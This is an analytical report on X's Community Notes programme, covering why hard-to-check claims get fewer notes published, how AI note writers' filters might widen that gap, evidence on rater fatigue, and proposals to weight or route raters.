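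The leading note on a post had 69 ratings on average, and each step up the difficulty scale was associated with about 6.5 fewer. Helpful ratings fell by 5.1 per step, while "not helpful" ratings fell by only 1.3, which was not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that raters avoid hard claims rather than rating them and disagreeing. Raters have little incentive to take on these claims, since unofficial leaderboards recognize prolific note writers but not raters, and anyone who skips a difficult note can assume that somebody else will rate it.

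This matters more because participants found hard-to-check claims more believable, rating the hardest posts 2.8 out of 5 on average and the easiest 1.7. Posts that were both hard to check and plausible made up 22% of the sample, and 4.6% of them had a published note, compared with 10.5% of easy-to-check posts. Wack and colleagues also cite Jalbert and Wack (2026), who found that removing false content reduces belief in conspiracies only if the content is plausible, although people asked what to remove tend to pick implausible content.

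These percentages are based on small numbers of posts. The 4.6% is about 23 of the 496 hard and plausible posts. The rate for easy posts would have given about 52.

### Whether effort explains the gap

The two participants who judged a post hardly agreed on how difficult it was, scoring 0.075 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. This is a limited problem for the finding, because random noise usually hides a relationship instead of creating one. The gap also widened when the researchers compared only posts judged by the same participant, so it doesn't come from some participants finding everything difficult. But the participants were not Community Notes raters, who may have more practice at checking claims.

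A bigger problem for the effort explanation is that the drop in ratings seems too small to account for most of the drop in publication. In the study's model, the link between difficulty and the number of ratings was small and just missed the usual standard for significance (*p* = 0.054). Each step up in difficulty lowered the odds of a published note by about 19%, but by a rough calculation from the study's estimates, the accompanying drop in ratings would lower them by only about 6%. Even that may be too high. Published notes go on collecting ratings, so some notes on hard claims may have few ratings because they weren't published.

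The mix of ratings points to other causes too. With each step, helpful ratings fell by about 14% of their average and "not helpful" ratings by about 4% of theirs. If raters were only skipping hard claims, both should have fallen by about the same proportion. Either the people who stayed away were mostly those who would have rated the notes helpful, or the people who did rate these notes liked them less.

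Raters had some reason to like notes on hard-to-check claims less. Notes on the hardest third of claims had 3.5 links on average, compared with 4.0 for the easiest third, and raters complained more often that these notes missed key points. A rater who withholds approval from a thinner note is doing the job properly. Wack and colleagues reply that the differences in quality are small, while the hardest claims drew about 25 fewer ratings than the easiest. That is fair, but counting links and words is a crude way to measure whether a note answers the claim.

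Raters would be right to leave hard claims alone if those claims were more often true, but this probably explains little of the gap between easy and hard posts. The researchers had language models with web search judge every post. The models called 18% of the easy posts true, 15% of the medium ones and 21% of the hard ones, with no significant trend. Even if none of the "true" posts deserved a note, the gap between the easiest and hardest posts would shrink only from 46% to about 44%. The models were less confident about hard posts and may have made more mistakes on them, but they would have to be wrong very often to overturn this result.

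The apparent effect of difficulty may also partly reflect political division. The study counted "helpful" and "not helpful" ratings but did not separate them by the raters' viewpoints. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), by Mohammadi and colleagues, cites research showing that accurate notes on more polarising topics are less likely to be published. But if harder claims were more divisive, we might expect raters to call notes on them biased more often, and they did not.

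Wack and colleagues chose vaccines as a tough test. They reasoned that people care enough about vaccines to make an effort, so the penalty for difficulty should be larger for other topics. It could also be smaller, because few topics have as much published science, and a claim about a local crime or a company's accounts may be hard to check for reasons unrelated to technical evidence.

The data also end before the first AI writer arrived. AI notes might make hard claims easier to rate, because a rater has to search less if a note cites good sources. When Li and Bakker compared their AI writer's notes with human notes on the same posts, raters who found a note at least somewhat helpful praised its sources more often if AI had written it (58.2% against 51.2%). But the AI notes' advantage varied by topic. On a scale from 0 to 1, moderate raters scored them 0.17 higher than human notes on health,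 where authoritative sources are plentiful. On AI-generated content, which often takes special tools to identify, the difference was 0.03 and could easily be due to chance. AI notes may therefore help raters most with claims that were already easier to check.

The study makes a good case that the programme corrects vaccine claims less often when they are hard to check. This is probably partly because raters avoid effort, but the study's numbers don't rule out that weaker notes and less favourable judgments matter at least as much.

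### How a filter could widen the gap

The Community Writer selects posts and drafts by predicting whether raters will publish a note. If notes on hard-to-check claims have succeeded about half as often as notes on easy ones, for whatever reason, accurate predictions will rank the hard claims lower, even if the software has no instruction to avoid them.

A cut-off can turn a moderate difference into a complete one. Suppose a feed contains 2,000 easy posts and 2,000 hard ones, a writer may submit 2,000 notes, and raters publish 9.3% of notes on easy claims and 5.0% on hard claims:

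| How the writer chooses posts | Notes on easy claims | Notes on hard claims | Published, easy | Published, hard | Published, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 1,000 | 1,000 | 93 | 50 | 143 |
| With a filter that recognises difficulty 60% of the time | 1,200 | 800 | 112 | 40 | 152 |
| With a filter that always recognises difficulty | 2,000 | 0 | 186 | 0 | 186 |

The perfect filter gets 30% more notes published but corrects none of the hard claims. It is still the best of the three by the measures X uses to reward AI writers.

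How close real filters come to the last row depends on how well they can identify claims that are hard to check. Wack and colleagues tried to predict difficulty from 15 features of a post's text, such as its length, capital letters, scientific terms and hedging words. Together these explained only 1.1% of the variation in participants' judgments. But the participants agreed so little that differences between posts accounted for only about 7.5% of the variation, which is the most that any features of a post could explain. These simple features therefore captured perhaps a seventh of that. The Community Writer's post-prediction model uses much more information, including a numerical summary of the text's meaning, so it may do better.

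Training could reinforce the pattern of avoiding hard-to-check claims, because the model learns from which posts ended up with a published note. If the Community Writer skips a hard claim and nobody else gets a note published on it, the post enters the next round of training as one that did not merit a note. When people do get notes published on such posts, those notes counteract this effect.

The choice of feed may also affect how hard the claims are to check. The largest feed, which is filtered most strictly, draws on questions people ask Grok about whether something is true. People often ask because they can't tell, so this feed probably contains many plausible claims. This is an inference, since nobody has published difficulty scores for the feeds.

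Withdrawing notes early seems to threaten hard claims less. In the vaccine study, the share of ratings that were "helpful" was about three percentage points lower for the hardest claims than for the easiest. If ratings arrived in random order, the chance that a note's first three were all "not helpful" would be about 10% for the hardest claims and 8% for the easiest. The software leaves up a note that raters ignore, because it acts only on ratings. The risk is greater if the first people to rate a note on a plausible claim tend to believe the claim, and those who check the sources rate it later.

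### What filtering removed in June 2026

Miller and colleagues found that the largest feed's coverage of posts with published human notes fell by about a quarter after filtering, from 73.4% to 55.8%. This drop is the best available measure of what filtering loses.

The post-prediction model appears to sort posts largely by audience size. The 83% of posts it removed had only 28% of the feed's views, and the posts it kept averaged about 12 times as many views. Much of the lost coverage may therefore be of posts with small audiences, whether their claims were easy or hard to check.

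But this figure can't show whether the filter avoids hard claims. It counts only posts on which people got a note published, which requires raters to take part and agree. If someone wrote a sound note on a difficult claim and too few people rated it, the filter can drop that post without lowering the coverage figure. Such losses could be far greater among hard claims without changing either percentage.

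The same applies to measures of the model's accuracy. Miller and colleagues test it against notes by other writers, so it scores well if it predicts what raters publish, even if it has learned to copy their neglect of claims that are hard to check.

### Where people write and AI does not

Miller and colleagues answer the worry about coverage by pointing to human writers, who can still write notes on any post. Their figures for posts with a published note in June divide up as follows:

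| Who proposed notes on the post | Share of posts with a published note |
|---|---|
| Only AI | 42% |
| Both, with an AI note published | 17% |
| Both, with only a human note published | 11% |
| Only people | 30% |

People and AI writers often cover different posts. In 41% of cases, the post would have had no published note without a human writer. Miller and colleagues interpret the 42% as a sign that people saw the AI note, found it helpful and chose not to write their own. Human writers may instead have missed some of these posts, in which case the AI note added something nobody else would have.

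Li and Bakker provide some evidence on whether people take on the hard claims that AI writers leave, which we can't tell from the division. They recorded why their AI writer declined to write a note, then looked at what people did with the same posts. When it declined for lack of evidence, people wrote a note on 45% of the posts and had one published on 12%. When it declined because the post didn't seem misleading, the figures were 39% and 8%.

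The AI writer skipped some posts because it had too little evidence. When people wrote notes on these posts, more than a quarter of the posts ended up with a published note, so somebody with better tools or more knowledge of the subject could find the evidence. People wrote notes on 94% of the skipped posts about sports and 73% of those about AI-generated content, but only 33% of those about politics and elections.

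AI writers also take on claims involving images and video. The R Street Institute found that they labelled posts as containing manipulated media in 39.4% of their notes, compared with 13.3% for people. Video made up 49% of the posts on which only Li and Bakker's AI writer had written a note, and 26% of a sample on which only people had. Tracing a clip to its source can take a lot of work, but rating the resulting note may be easy if it links to the original footage. This difference between writing and rating is one reason a claim's topic and format are poor measures of its difficulty.

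### What skipping hard claims saves

The argument that filters leave more ratings for other notes is convincing for posts that hardly anyone sees, but less so for claims that are hard to check, because notes on those claims also get fewer ratings.

The vaccine study estimates that the leading note on one of the easiest claims would draw about 79 ratings and have a 9.3% chance of publication, compared with about 53 ratings and a 5.0% chance for one of the hardest claims. Dividing ratings by the chance of publication gives a rough measure of the ratings needed per published note, which is only about 25% higher for the hard claim. A filter based only on the chance of publication would rate the hard claim a little over half as promising as the easy one.

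The extra ratings a hard claim needs are worthwhile if correcting a believable falsehood does at least 25% more good than correcting an obvious one. A difference that large seems likely, given how few people believed the easiest claims, but the study did not measure how much good each correction did.

Raters also probably wouldn't spend the time saved by skipping hard claims where it is most needed. If they prefer easy notes, they will mostly spend it on other easy notes, which may get more notes published but won't help with the claims the filter left out.

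### Data that would decide the question

X could find out whether raters avoid notes that are hard to check by comparing how many raters see each note with how many rate it. If hard notes get as many views from raters as easy ones but fewer ratings, raters are skipping them. If hard notes get fewer views, the problem is visibility.

To test the filters, independent judges could score how hard each post in a sample from the feeds is to check. The Community Writer's team could then compare how many easy and hard posts with similar numbers of views pass each filter. If agreement were as low as in the vaccine study, each post would need about 29 judges for their average score to reach a reliability of 0.7, a common minimum in survey research. Experienced fact-checkers might agree more often, in which case fewer would be needed.

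This comparison would show whether the filters remove hard-to-check claims more often, but not whether notes on those claims would have succeeded. To find that out, the team would have to turn the filters off for a random sample of posts, submit the best available notes, and leave them up even if the first ratings were poor. If notes on the hard claims were then published nearly as often as notes on the easy ones, the filters would be discarding useful corrections. If they failed even after many raters from both ends of the viewpoint scale had seen them, the filters would be predicting the ratings accurately, though the claims would still need correcting some other way.

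## Whether raters tire or leave

Rater fatigue occurs when the workload wears volunteers down, so that they rate less, rate carelessly or stop. A volunteer who skips a difficult note may not be fatigued and may simply prefer easier ones. No published study appears to have tracked individual raters since AI writers arrived in September 2025, so it is unknown whether any of this has happened.

The data for such a study exist. The R Street Institute writes that it cannot observe raters individually, but X's public files record who gave each rating, under an anonymous code, and when. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, used these files to follow the same 1,202 people through a rule change in 2022. Each form of fatigue should leave its own trace:

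| Form of fatigue | Possible measure | What could look the same |
|---|---|---|
| Rating less | Ratings per week by people who were already active | Less time on X, or fewer posts worth a note |
| Rating carelessly | Seconds between a person's ratings, or how often they tick no reasons | Practice, which also makes people faster |
| Leaving | No ratings for 90 days after regular activity | Quitting X altogether |

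In the 2022 episode, X began to tie the right to write notes to how often a person's ratings matched the eventual verdict. The share of raters on the minority side of the viewpoint scale then fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained there moved towards the middle. Alimohammadi and colleagues attribute this to people guessing what the majority would say. Anyone who looked only at the ratings might have mistaken the change for fatigue or loss of interest among the minority.

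### Headcounts and totals

Raters have not left in large numbers. The 605,000 people active in a month are 43% of everyone who ever took part, according to Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues. Note writers are much less persistent. About 40,000 write in a given month, at most 14% of the more than 280,000 who had ever written a note when Indicator published *Community fact-checking on X survived Elon Musk. It may not survive AI*.

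Newcomers may be arriving more slowly. The number of people who have ever taken part grew by about 29,000 a month during 2025 and by 21,000 to 26,000 a month in the first half of 2026, depending on the exact dates of the counts.

In *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026) counted about 184 million ratings and 2.2 million notes up to 2 December 2025, or 84 ratings per note. The R Street Institute's totals for September 2025 to March 2026 give 79 ratings per note. Volunteers were not giving up by the spring, but AI had written only 7.4% of the notes in those seven months, and most of the growth in AI-written notes came later.

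Ratings per note is a poor gauge of fatigue anyway, because

ratings per note = active raters × ratings per rater ÷ number of notes

Dilution therefore lowers the figure even if every volunteer works as hard as before. Only ratings per rater would show whether people are tiring.

### How much depends on a few people

A count of active raters could also miss serious fatigue, because a small group gives most of the ratings. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) found in *Two Fault Lines* that the most active 1% of raters gave 23.1% of all ratings and the most active 10% gave 61.5%.

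To see what this means in practice, we can apply those shares to 605,000 raters and five million ratings a month, which is about the rate in the R Street Institute's data:

| Group | People | Ratings a month | Ratings per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most active 1% | 6,050 | 1.16 million | 191 |
| Next 9% | 54,450 | 1.92 million | 35 |
| Everyone else | 544,500 | 1.93 million | 3.5 |

If half of the top group quit, the programme would lose 0.5% of its active raters and nearly 12% of its ratings. If half of the bottom group quit, it would lose 45% of its active raters but only 19% of its ratings. The table is rough because it combines figures from different periods, and long-time raters account for much of the long-run totals.

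The imbalance is much older than AI writers. Nudo and colleagues measured it with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone gives the same number of ratings and 1 if one person gives them all. The coefficient rose from 0.69 in 2021 to 0.78 in 2022 and has stayed near 0.8 since. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* cites similar patterns on Wikipedia and Reddit. So a high concentration doesn't show that ordinary raters have tired, but it means the programme could suffer badly if a few thousand people did.

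Nudo and colleagues also reran X's algorithm without the most active raters. When they removed ten people out of about 1.3 million, 4,587 of 152,565 published notes (3%) lost that status, and 7,768 rejected notes were no longer rejected. Fatigue would have a smaller effect, because removing those ten people erases every rating they ever gave. If those raters stopped rating, their past ratings would remain, and other volunteers might rate some of the notes they would have rated.

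Losing heavy raters would also change the mix of raters who remain. Among people who rated notes on posts by identifiably Republican or Democratic accounts, the most active tenth were the most polarised and leaned towards the Republican side. They also returned to the same authors repeatedly. The number of different authors a rater covers levels off at around 430, compared with 970 when Nudo and colleagues shuffle the authors at random. If heavy raters at one end of the viewpoint scale burned out first, notes under certain authors' posts would get stuck for lack of approval from that end, and this effect of tiredness would be easy to mistake for political disagreement.

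### Raters who do not return to a revised note

Raters have more to do in the Collaborative Notes pilot than in the main programme, because Grok keeps revising a note and they may have to judge it several times. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, which covers the pilot's first three months, has the only figures on repeat rating since AI writers arrived. On posts with at least two versions of a note, 40.9% of the people who rated the first version also rated the second. The share was 30.5% for the third version and 21.7% for the fifth.

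Fatigue doesn't fit this pattern well. If each revision wore raters down further, we would expect the losses to get steeper, but most of the loss comes between the first and second versions, and then it slows. Many raters probably never see the revision, since they tend to rate what they come across while browsing. The researchers suggest that X could notify earlier raters when a new version appears, which would make little sense if those raters had already seen it and were tired of it. However, the raters who stay for a fifth version are presumably the keenest, and their persistence could hide growing weariness among the rest.

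The pilot relies on people who already rate a lot. Its raters had given an average of 936 ratings each, compared with 252 for raters of other notes, and 83.3% had earned the right to write notes themselves. The researchers speculate that being expected to write suggestions puts people off, and that a dislike of working on AI drafts may too. Only 4.8% of the suggestions contained objections to the use of AI, though anyone who objected strongly would probably not have taken part. The extra load is still small, at 1% to 2% of the roughly five million ratings a month.

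### What happened to authors

Most talk of fatigue in the programme is based on people who write notes. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues found that 40% of those who wrote their first note in the second half of 2023 were still writing a year later, compared with 34% of those who started in the first half of 2024 and 31% of those who started in the second half. Indicator's report on an earlier version of this work said that the community "may be showing signs of fatigue".

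AI writers can't have caused most of that decline, because only the last group reached its one-year mark after they arrived. Raters may also behave differently from authors, because writing a note takes far longer than rating one, and an author whose note goes unpublished has more reason to be disappointed.

Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues tested whether disappointment drives authors away. They compared newcomers whose first note scored just above the publication threshold of 0.40 with newcomers whose first note scored just below it. Notes this close to the threshold should be similar in quality, so publication is the most likely cause of any difference in what their authors do next. About 69% of newcomers just below the threshold wrote a second note. Publication raised the chance of a second note by an estimated 9.6 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 3.3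 points to a rise of 23.5. The earlier version of the paper had put the effect at 5%, which Indicator took as apparent confirmation that publication keeps authors writing. The newer estimate is larger but too imprecise to confirm that publication has this effect.

For a short time in May 2025, X accidentally displayed no notes, and the number of contributors fell to 57% of its usual level. Many people may have lost interest because nobody could see the results, or they may have come across fewer notes while browsing and had nothing to prompt them. More than half kept contributing, so visible results can't be the only motive, at least over a few days.

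In CJR's *Get Noted* (2025), one contributor said he had joined after friends took hydroxychloroquine because of false claims about Covid-19. Another had left because he disliked what X had become. Two people are too few to generalize from, but the second case shows that volunteers can leave for reasons unrelated to how many notes they have to rate.

Grok may be another such reason. Indicator's *Grok, is this true* describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who projected participation from the three months before X introduced the chatbot and compared the projection with actual participation in the three months after. The numbers of contributors, notes, ratings and requests for notes all fell significantly below the projection. Three months is a short base for a projection, and this method can't separate Grok's effect from that of anything else that changed on X that spring.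 But if the finding is right, ratings were already falling months before the first AI writer, because users had found a quicker way to check a claim. Anyone who simply compared ratings before and after September 2025 could easily blame AI notes for that decline.

### What faster verdicts rule out

The median time to a verdict had fallen to about five hours by early 2026, which is evidence against a general slowdown among raters. AI notes at first took longer than human notes to reach a verdict but later caught up, which the R Street Institute interprets as raters getting used to them.

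Tired raters could even lower the median time to a verdict, because it leaves out notes that never get one. Suppose nine notes get verdicts after 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 10, 15, 24 and 45 hours, for a median of seven hours. If raters tire and the three slowest notes never get verdicts, the median falls to four hours, and the programme appears faster even though it has lost a third of its verdicts.

That probably didn't happen on X, where the number of published notes was rising, so a general slowdown before the spring of 2026 is unlikely. Carelessness is harder to rule out, since people who barely read a note can also reach a verdict quickly. The R Street Institute leaves open whether the speed would last if AI wrote 20% or more of all notes, and the Community Writer alone was writing 41% by June.

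### Two predictions about AI notes

AI notes could plausibly drive volunteers away or keep them. Raters often mark AI notes as unnecessary, and those who keep opening notes that correct jokes may eventually stop. Indicator also expected a growing backlog to lower the share of human notes that get published. That would discourage authors, many of whom also rate.

Miller and colleagues expect the opposite. They write that contributors find it "satisfying" to rate a note that X goes on to publish, and that this could improve retention, but they present no retention data. A rating has a 29% chance of going to a published note if the Community Writer wrote the note, and 17% if a top writer did. For someone who rates 20 notes a month, that means about six published notes instead of three or four. But some of those ratings arrive after the note is already public, when the rater has little reason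 to feel responsible for its publication. And if having a first note published has no clear effect on its author, seeing someone else's note published is unlikely to have a large effect on a rater.

A rater might enjoy seeing notes published and still get fed up with the unnecessary ones. Which feeling is stronger would then depend on how well the AI writers filter their drafts.

### A test that would separate them

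Outside researchers could test the satisfaction effect by applying the threshold comparison to raters. Among people whose first rating was "helpful", they would compare those for whom the note they rated ended up just above 0.40 with those for whom it ended up just below. If Miller and colleagues are right, more of the first group should still be rating three months later. People who have rated notes outnumber the original study's first-time authors by up to ten to one, so the confidence interval could narrow from 27 percentage points to about eight. It would narrow less in practice, because everyone who rated the same note shares its outcome.

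To study whether AI notes tire raters or drive them away, researchers could follow people who were already rating before September 2025 and compare those who later saw many AI notes with those who saw few. They would have to estimate each person's exposure from the languages and topics that person rated before then. Otherwise, AI notes would seem to keep people rating merely because keen raters rate more notes of every kind.

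X could get a clearer answer from a three-month experiment that shows half of a random sample of raters far fewer AI notes. Within each half, X would promptly tell some raters whenever a note they had rated was published, and tell the others nothing. If publication keeps people rating, the raters who are told about it should stay longer, however many AI notes they see.

The effect of the load is harder to measure, because people who see fewer AI notes have more time for human ones and might rate more of them during the experiment without being any less tired. So X should then show everyone the same notes again for a month. If the group that had fewer AI notes still rates more, or more carefully, the load had been tiring the others. If the two groups quickly become alike, AI notes had only been taking up their time.

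## Proposals to direct raters and to need fewer ratings

X could reduce raters' workload by showing them fewer AI notes, but it could also make better use of the ratings volunteers already give. It could send raters to the notes where another rating matters most, or reach verdicts from fewer ratings. A more controversial option is to let software do some of the judging.

### How X already directs raters

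Contributors have a "Needs Your Help" tab, which lists up to ten posts with notes that need ratings. X also previews some of these notes in contributors' timelines and sends alerts about them to randomly selected contributors, within a frequency limit that each person sets. *Needs Your Help ranking*, part of the programme's guide, explains how X picks the notes. X favours recent posts that it expects to get many likes and reposts. A note is more likely to appear if its first raters liked it, if its score is close to the publication threshold and if its author has a good record. Notes that already have many ratings or a low score are less likely to appear.

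Notes containing words such as "spam" or "dropship" are also less likely to appear, because contributors complained that such notes sometimes overwhelmed the tab. X says it keeps experimenting with these rules, so the details may have changed.

The rules favour popular posts, so they do little for a neglected note on a post that few people see. It is also unclear how many ratings they direct, because most ratings in the pilot came from ordinary browsing. But even a small share could matter, because giving every neglected note ten more ratings would take only about 5% of all ratings.

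### Sending raters to writers with good records

The R Street Institute proposes sending raters first to notes by writers with a high verdict success rate. X's guide already lists the author's record among the queue's criteria, and Miller and colleagues confirm that top writers get priority in notifications, though the institute believes the queue ignores writers' records. The proposal would therefore change which record counts and how much.

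The verdict success rate is a poor basis for directing raters, because it leaves out stuck notes, which are neither published nor rejected. Suppose two writers each have 100 well-rated notes. The first has 20 published and 4 rejected, a verdict success rate of 83%. The second has 5 published and none rejected, a rate of 100%. Raters would go to the second writer first, and one in 20 of the notes they rated would be published, instead of one in five.

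Writers can also raise this rate by deleting notes that raters are about to reject. The hit rate, which counts stuck and deleted notes, would be harder to inflate.

Any system that assigns raters based on writers' past records can also entrench the writers who are already ahead. Suppose two writers' notes are equally good, but X sends 20 raters to each note by the established writer and seven to each note by the newcomer. Seven ratings are enough to reject a note but too few to publish one, so the newcomer can accumulate rejections but no published notes. After a few months, the newcomer's poor record would appear to justify assigning those notes fewer raters.

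X could reserve some ratings for new writers. If each new writer's first 30 notes got 20 ratings apiece, a writer whose notes deserve publication 20% of the time would have a 96% chance of getting at least three published, compared with 19% for a writer whose notes deserve it 5% of the time. This would be a useful test, and it would require 600 ratings per writer.

But people write too few notes to take it. The average active writer proposes about one and a half a month, so writing 30 would take more than a year and a half.

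X's existing standard for top writers is even harder for people to meet. A top writer needs a lifetime hit rate of at least 4% and at least ten more published notes than rejected ones. At the average rates in the R Street Institute's data, a human writer would need to write about 207 notes to have ten more published than rejected, which would take more than a decade at one and a half notes a month. An AI writer would need about 64, which an account with a limit of 50 a day could submit in two days. It is unclear whether AI accounts can be top writers, but the R Street Institute's version of routing would include them. The Community Writer would probably benefit most, because it writes the most notes and withdraws its failures.

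Writers who cover divisive subjects would also be at a disadvantage, because political notes succeed less often. X could correct for this by comparing writers only with others who cover the same topic, but it makes more sense to judge each note by its own early ratings, as X already does in part. Then a newcomer's good note can attract raters even though its writer has no long record.

### Finding raters from the missing side

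Some stuck notes need only a couple of approvals from contributors at one end of the viewpoint scale, where nobody has rated them yet. Suppose 40% of contributors are at that end, and one in ten people who get an alert respond. X would have to alert about 50 contributors at random to get two ratings from that end, and would also get three ratings it doesn't need. If it alerted only people at that end, about 20 alerts would be enough.

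In simulations by Truong and colleagues, the algorithm published fewer bad notes and missed fewer good ones when raters mostly rated notes from the opposite side than when they mostly rated notes from their own. It still missed many good notes.

However, this advantage assumes honest raters. When the researchers added people who deliberately marked down good notes, the algorithm held up best if raters chose notes without regard to viewpoint and was easier to break if they preferred either side. On X, targeted alerts could show partisan raters the notes they most want to suppress. Random alerts need more ratings but are harder to exploit, so X might do best to target only notes that already have strong support from one side.

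### Recruiting more raters

The R Street Institute also wants X to reward raters. Their main reward now is the right to write notes, which has no value to someone who only wants to rate. The institute suggests starting with badges and anonymous leaderboards for accuracy, then adding early access to new features and perhaps free X Premium subscriptions for the best raters. It acknowledges that material rewards carry the highest risk of gaming.

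Bringing back lapsed raters may not add many ratings. Around 800,000 people have taken part in the past but are not active in a given month. If one in ten came back and rated as often as the less active 90% of current raters, at about 3.5 ratings a month, the total would rise by only 6%. Rewards would have to increase the number of heavy raters to raise the total substantially.

Another problem is that badges for "accuracy", which here means agreement with the eventual verdict, could push raters towards the middle. Raters in the minority moved that way after X tied writing rights to such agreement in 2022.

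Meta went further in September 2025 and tested letting anyone rate a note with a thumbs up or down, according to Engadget's *Meta tests letting anyone rate Community Notes*. The same change would help X less than it seems, because X doesn't count a new rater's ratings until that person has given at least ten, according to its *Contributor helpfulness scores*. At 3.5 ratings a month, reaching ten takes about three months.

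Dropping the requirement would be risky. Goyal and colleagues point out that the algorithm treats an unfamiliar rater as politically neutral, and that support from apparently neutral raters raises a note's score the most. Support from many new raters on the same political side could therefore count as agreement across viewpoints.

### Giving better raters more influence

Once X's basic model has dropped unreliable raters and allowed for leniency and viewpoint, it gives everyone left equal influence on a note's quality score. Goyal and colleagues, at Stanford, propose replacing this equal influence with a weight for each rater. Their model adds one term, *ρ*, to the usual equation:

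*r*ᵤₙ = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *ρ*ᵤ · *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ · *f*ₙ + *ε*ᵤₙ

Here *ρ*ᵤ measures how strongly a rater responds to the quality of notes. It is 1 by default and can't fall below 0. If a rater flips a coin, or approves of everything, the ratings say nothing about quality and *ρ* should be low. The note's quality score becomes

quality score = sum of (*ρ* × adjusted rating) ÷ (sum of *ρ*² + λ)

where adjusted ratings and λ mean the same as before.

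Take two raters, Ana with a *ρ* of 1.2 and Ben with a *ρ* of 0.5, and leave out λ:

| Adjusted ratings | Score with equal influence | Score with *ρ* |
|---|---|---|
| Ana 0.6, Ben 0 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| Ana 0, Ben 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.18 |

If Ana and Ben had equal influence, it would make no difference which of them liked the note, but in the new model Ana's approval counts more than twice as much as Ben's.

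The algorithm estimates *ρ* by checking whether a person's adjusted ratings rise and fall with the notes' quality scores. This takes a fair number of ratings. If the squares of those scores average 0.1, the paper's settings would lower *ρ* for someone who rates at random to about 0.5 after 20 ratings and 0.1 after 200.

A simpler scheme would give more weight to raters whose behaviour the model predicts well. This would reward the most partisan raters, because someone who always approves of one party's notes is very predictable. Goyal and colleagues found this pattern in X's data.

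They tested their own model on 45 million ratings that 412,000 people gave to about 365,000 notes in the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. The weights were modest, with 80% of raters between 0.79 and 1.21. They were also fairly stable for active raters. When the researchers split each person's ratings in half at random and estimated sensitivity to quality from each half, the two estimates correlated at 0.89 among people with at least 500 ratings, but at only 0.33 among those with 20 to 50.

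To measure the reduction in ratings, the researchers estimated each note's quality from a small number of its ratings and compared this estimate with the same model's later one. The new model needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to match the current algorithm's accuracy. For example, it was as accurate with about 15 ratings as the current algorithm was with 20.

If the saving is 27%, the existing ratings would cover 37% more notes, which is about half of the 70% increase in notes that the Community Writer caused in June.

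### Whether weighting would help neglected notes

The test used only notes that eventually got at least 200 ratings. The median human-written note has 23, so the result is weak evidence about notes that are short of raters. Notes on popular posts may also attract more experienced raters, whose weights the algorithm can estimate more accurately.

Each model was also scored against its own later estimate, so a model could do well by settling quickly on the wrong answer. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge this and ran a second test on simulated notes whose true quality they knew. The new model was more accurate in that test too, but only slightly when there were no bad raters.

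The paper has another result that may matter more for neglected notes. The researchers used either the first ratings to arrive or a random selection of all the ratings a note eventually got. Their error figures convert into correlations with the later estimate, where 1 is a perfect match:

| Ratings used | Current, first to arrive | Current, random | New, first to arrive | New, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
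| 10 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| 40 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.92 |

With 10 or 20 ratings, replacing the first raters with a random selection improves the current algorithm about as much as adding *ρ* does. The first people to rate a note evidently differ from those who rate it later. X could get some of the same benefit by sending more early alerts to random contributors, without giving anyone extra influence. The comparison slightly favors random selection, because some later raters may have seen the note after it was published.

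Weighting would not directly help a note with six ratings, since X would still require about ten. If X lowered the minimum by the same 27%, notes would need seven or eight. But the paper gives no figure for the reduction at ten ratings, and a correlation of 0.60 would still allow many mistakes. Weighting would also do little for notes that divide raters by viewpoint, because X would still require agreement.

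### Biased and coordinated raters

Reaching verdicts from fewer ratings leaves less room for error if some raters are dishonest. Truong and colleagues simulated raters who judged most notes honestly but marked down any note good enough to publish. Once these dishonest raters made up about 12% of all raters, the algorithm published none of the good notes. Blocking all the good notes on one side took about 20% and hardly affected notes on the other side. When the honest raters were polarised or selective, as few as 5% dishonest raters could block nearly all the good notes.

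X's filter for unreliable raters failed at around the same 12%. It compares people's ratings with the provisional verdicts, so bad raters look reliable once they can change those verdicts.

These percentages assume that bad raters are no more active than others. A small minority gives so many of the ratings on X that a group much smaller than 12% could do similar damage if its members rated a lot.

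The *ρ* weights also depend on quality scores that the raters themselves produce. The weights still worked well when Goyal and colleagues corrupted the ratings of up to 100,000 of the 173,000 most active raters. The corrupted raters received much lower weights than honest ones. But they rated according to their politics, rated at random or approved of everything, so they were easier to spot than the raters in the other study, who rated honestly until a good note appeared.

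In a tougher test, groups of 10 to 80 established raters all marked down popular notes from the other side. The notes' scores moved 8% to 39% less than under the current algorithm, which is still far from full protection.

A patient attacker could also build up a good record before rating dishonestly. Suppose someone rates 200 notes honestly, has a *ρ* of 1, and then marks down five good notes with quality scores of 0.5. If the attacker's adjusted ratings of those notes are −0.5, *ρ* falls only to about 0.89 under the paper's formula. The researchers suggest giving recent ratings more weight, which would make the drop larger.

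Honest raters may change their behaviour as well. The online essay *Community Notes by X* objects that X's existing filter requires people both to rate honestly and to predict what others will think. Weighting by *ρ* could worsen that conflict. Goyal and colleagues reply that the viewpoint term accounts for political disagreement, and that an expert who spots a real flaw will gain weight once others agree. But on a technical claim, most raters may never learn that the expert was right.

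### Combining rival notes

If a post has three notes with eight ratings each, none has enough ratings to be published, but a single note with all 24 would have enough. Merging rival notes could therefore reduce the number of ratings needed. Supernotes, a 2025 method, uses a language model to combine the existing notes on a post into one. According to Miller and colleagues, its developers tested it on recruited participants instead of in live use.

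However, the merged note is a new text. People who approved of one version have not judged the other, so their ratings can't simply carry over. Merging saves effort only if it happens before most people have rated the originals.

Merging notes also gives raters fewer chances to find one they like. If each of three notes has a 20% chance of publication and the chances are independent, at least one is published 49% of the time. A merged note would have to be much better than the originals to match that. Notes on the same post tend to fail for the same reasons, so the gap is smaller than this suggests. Still, where ratings are plentiful, keeping notes separate may be better.

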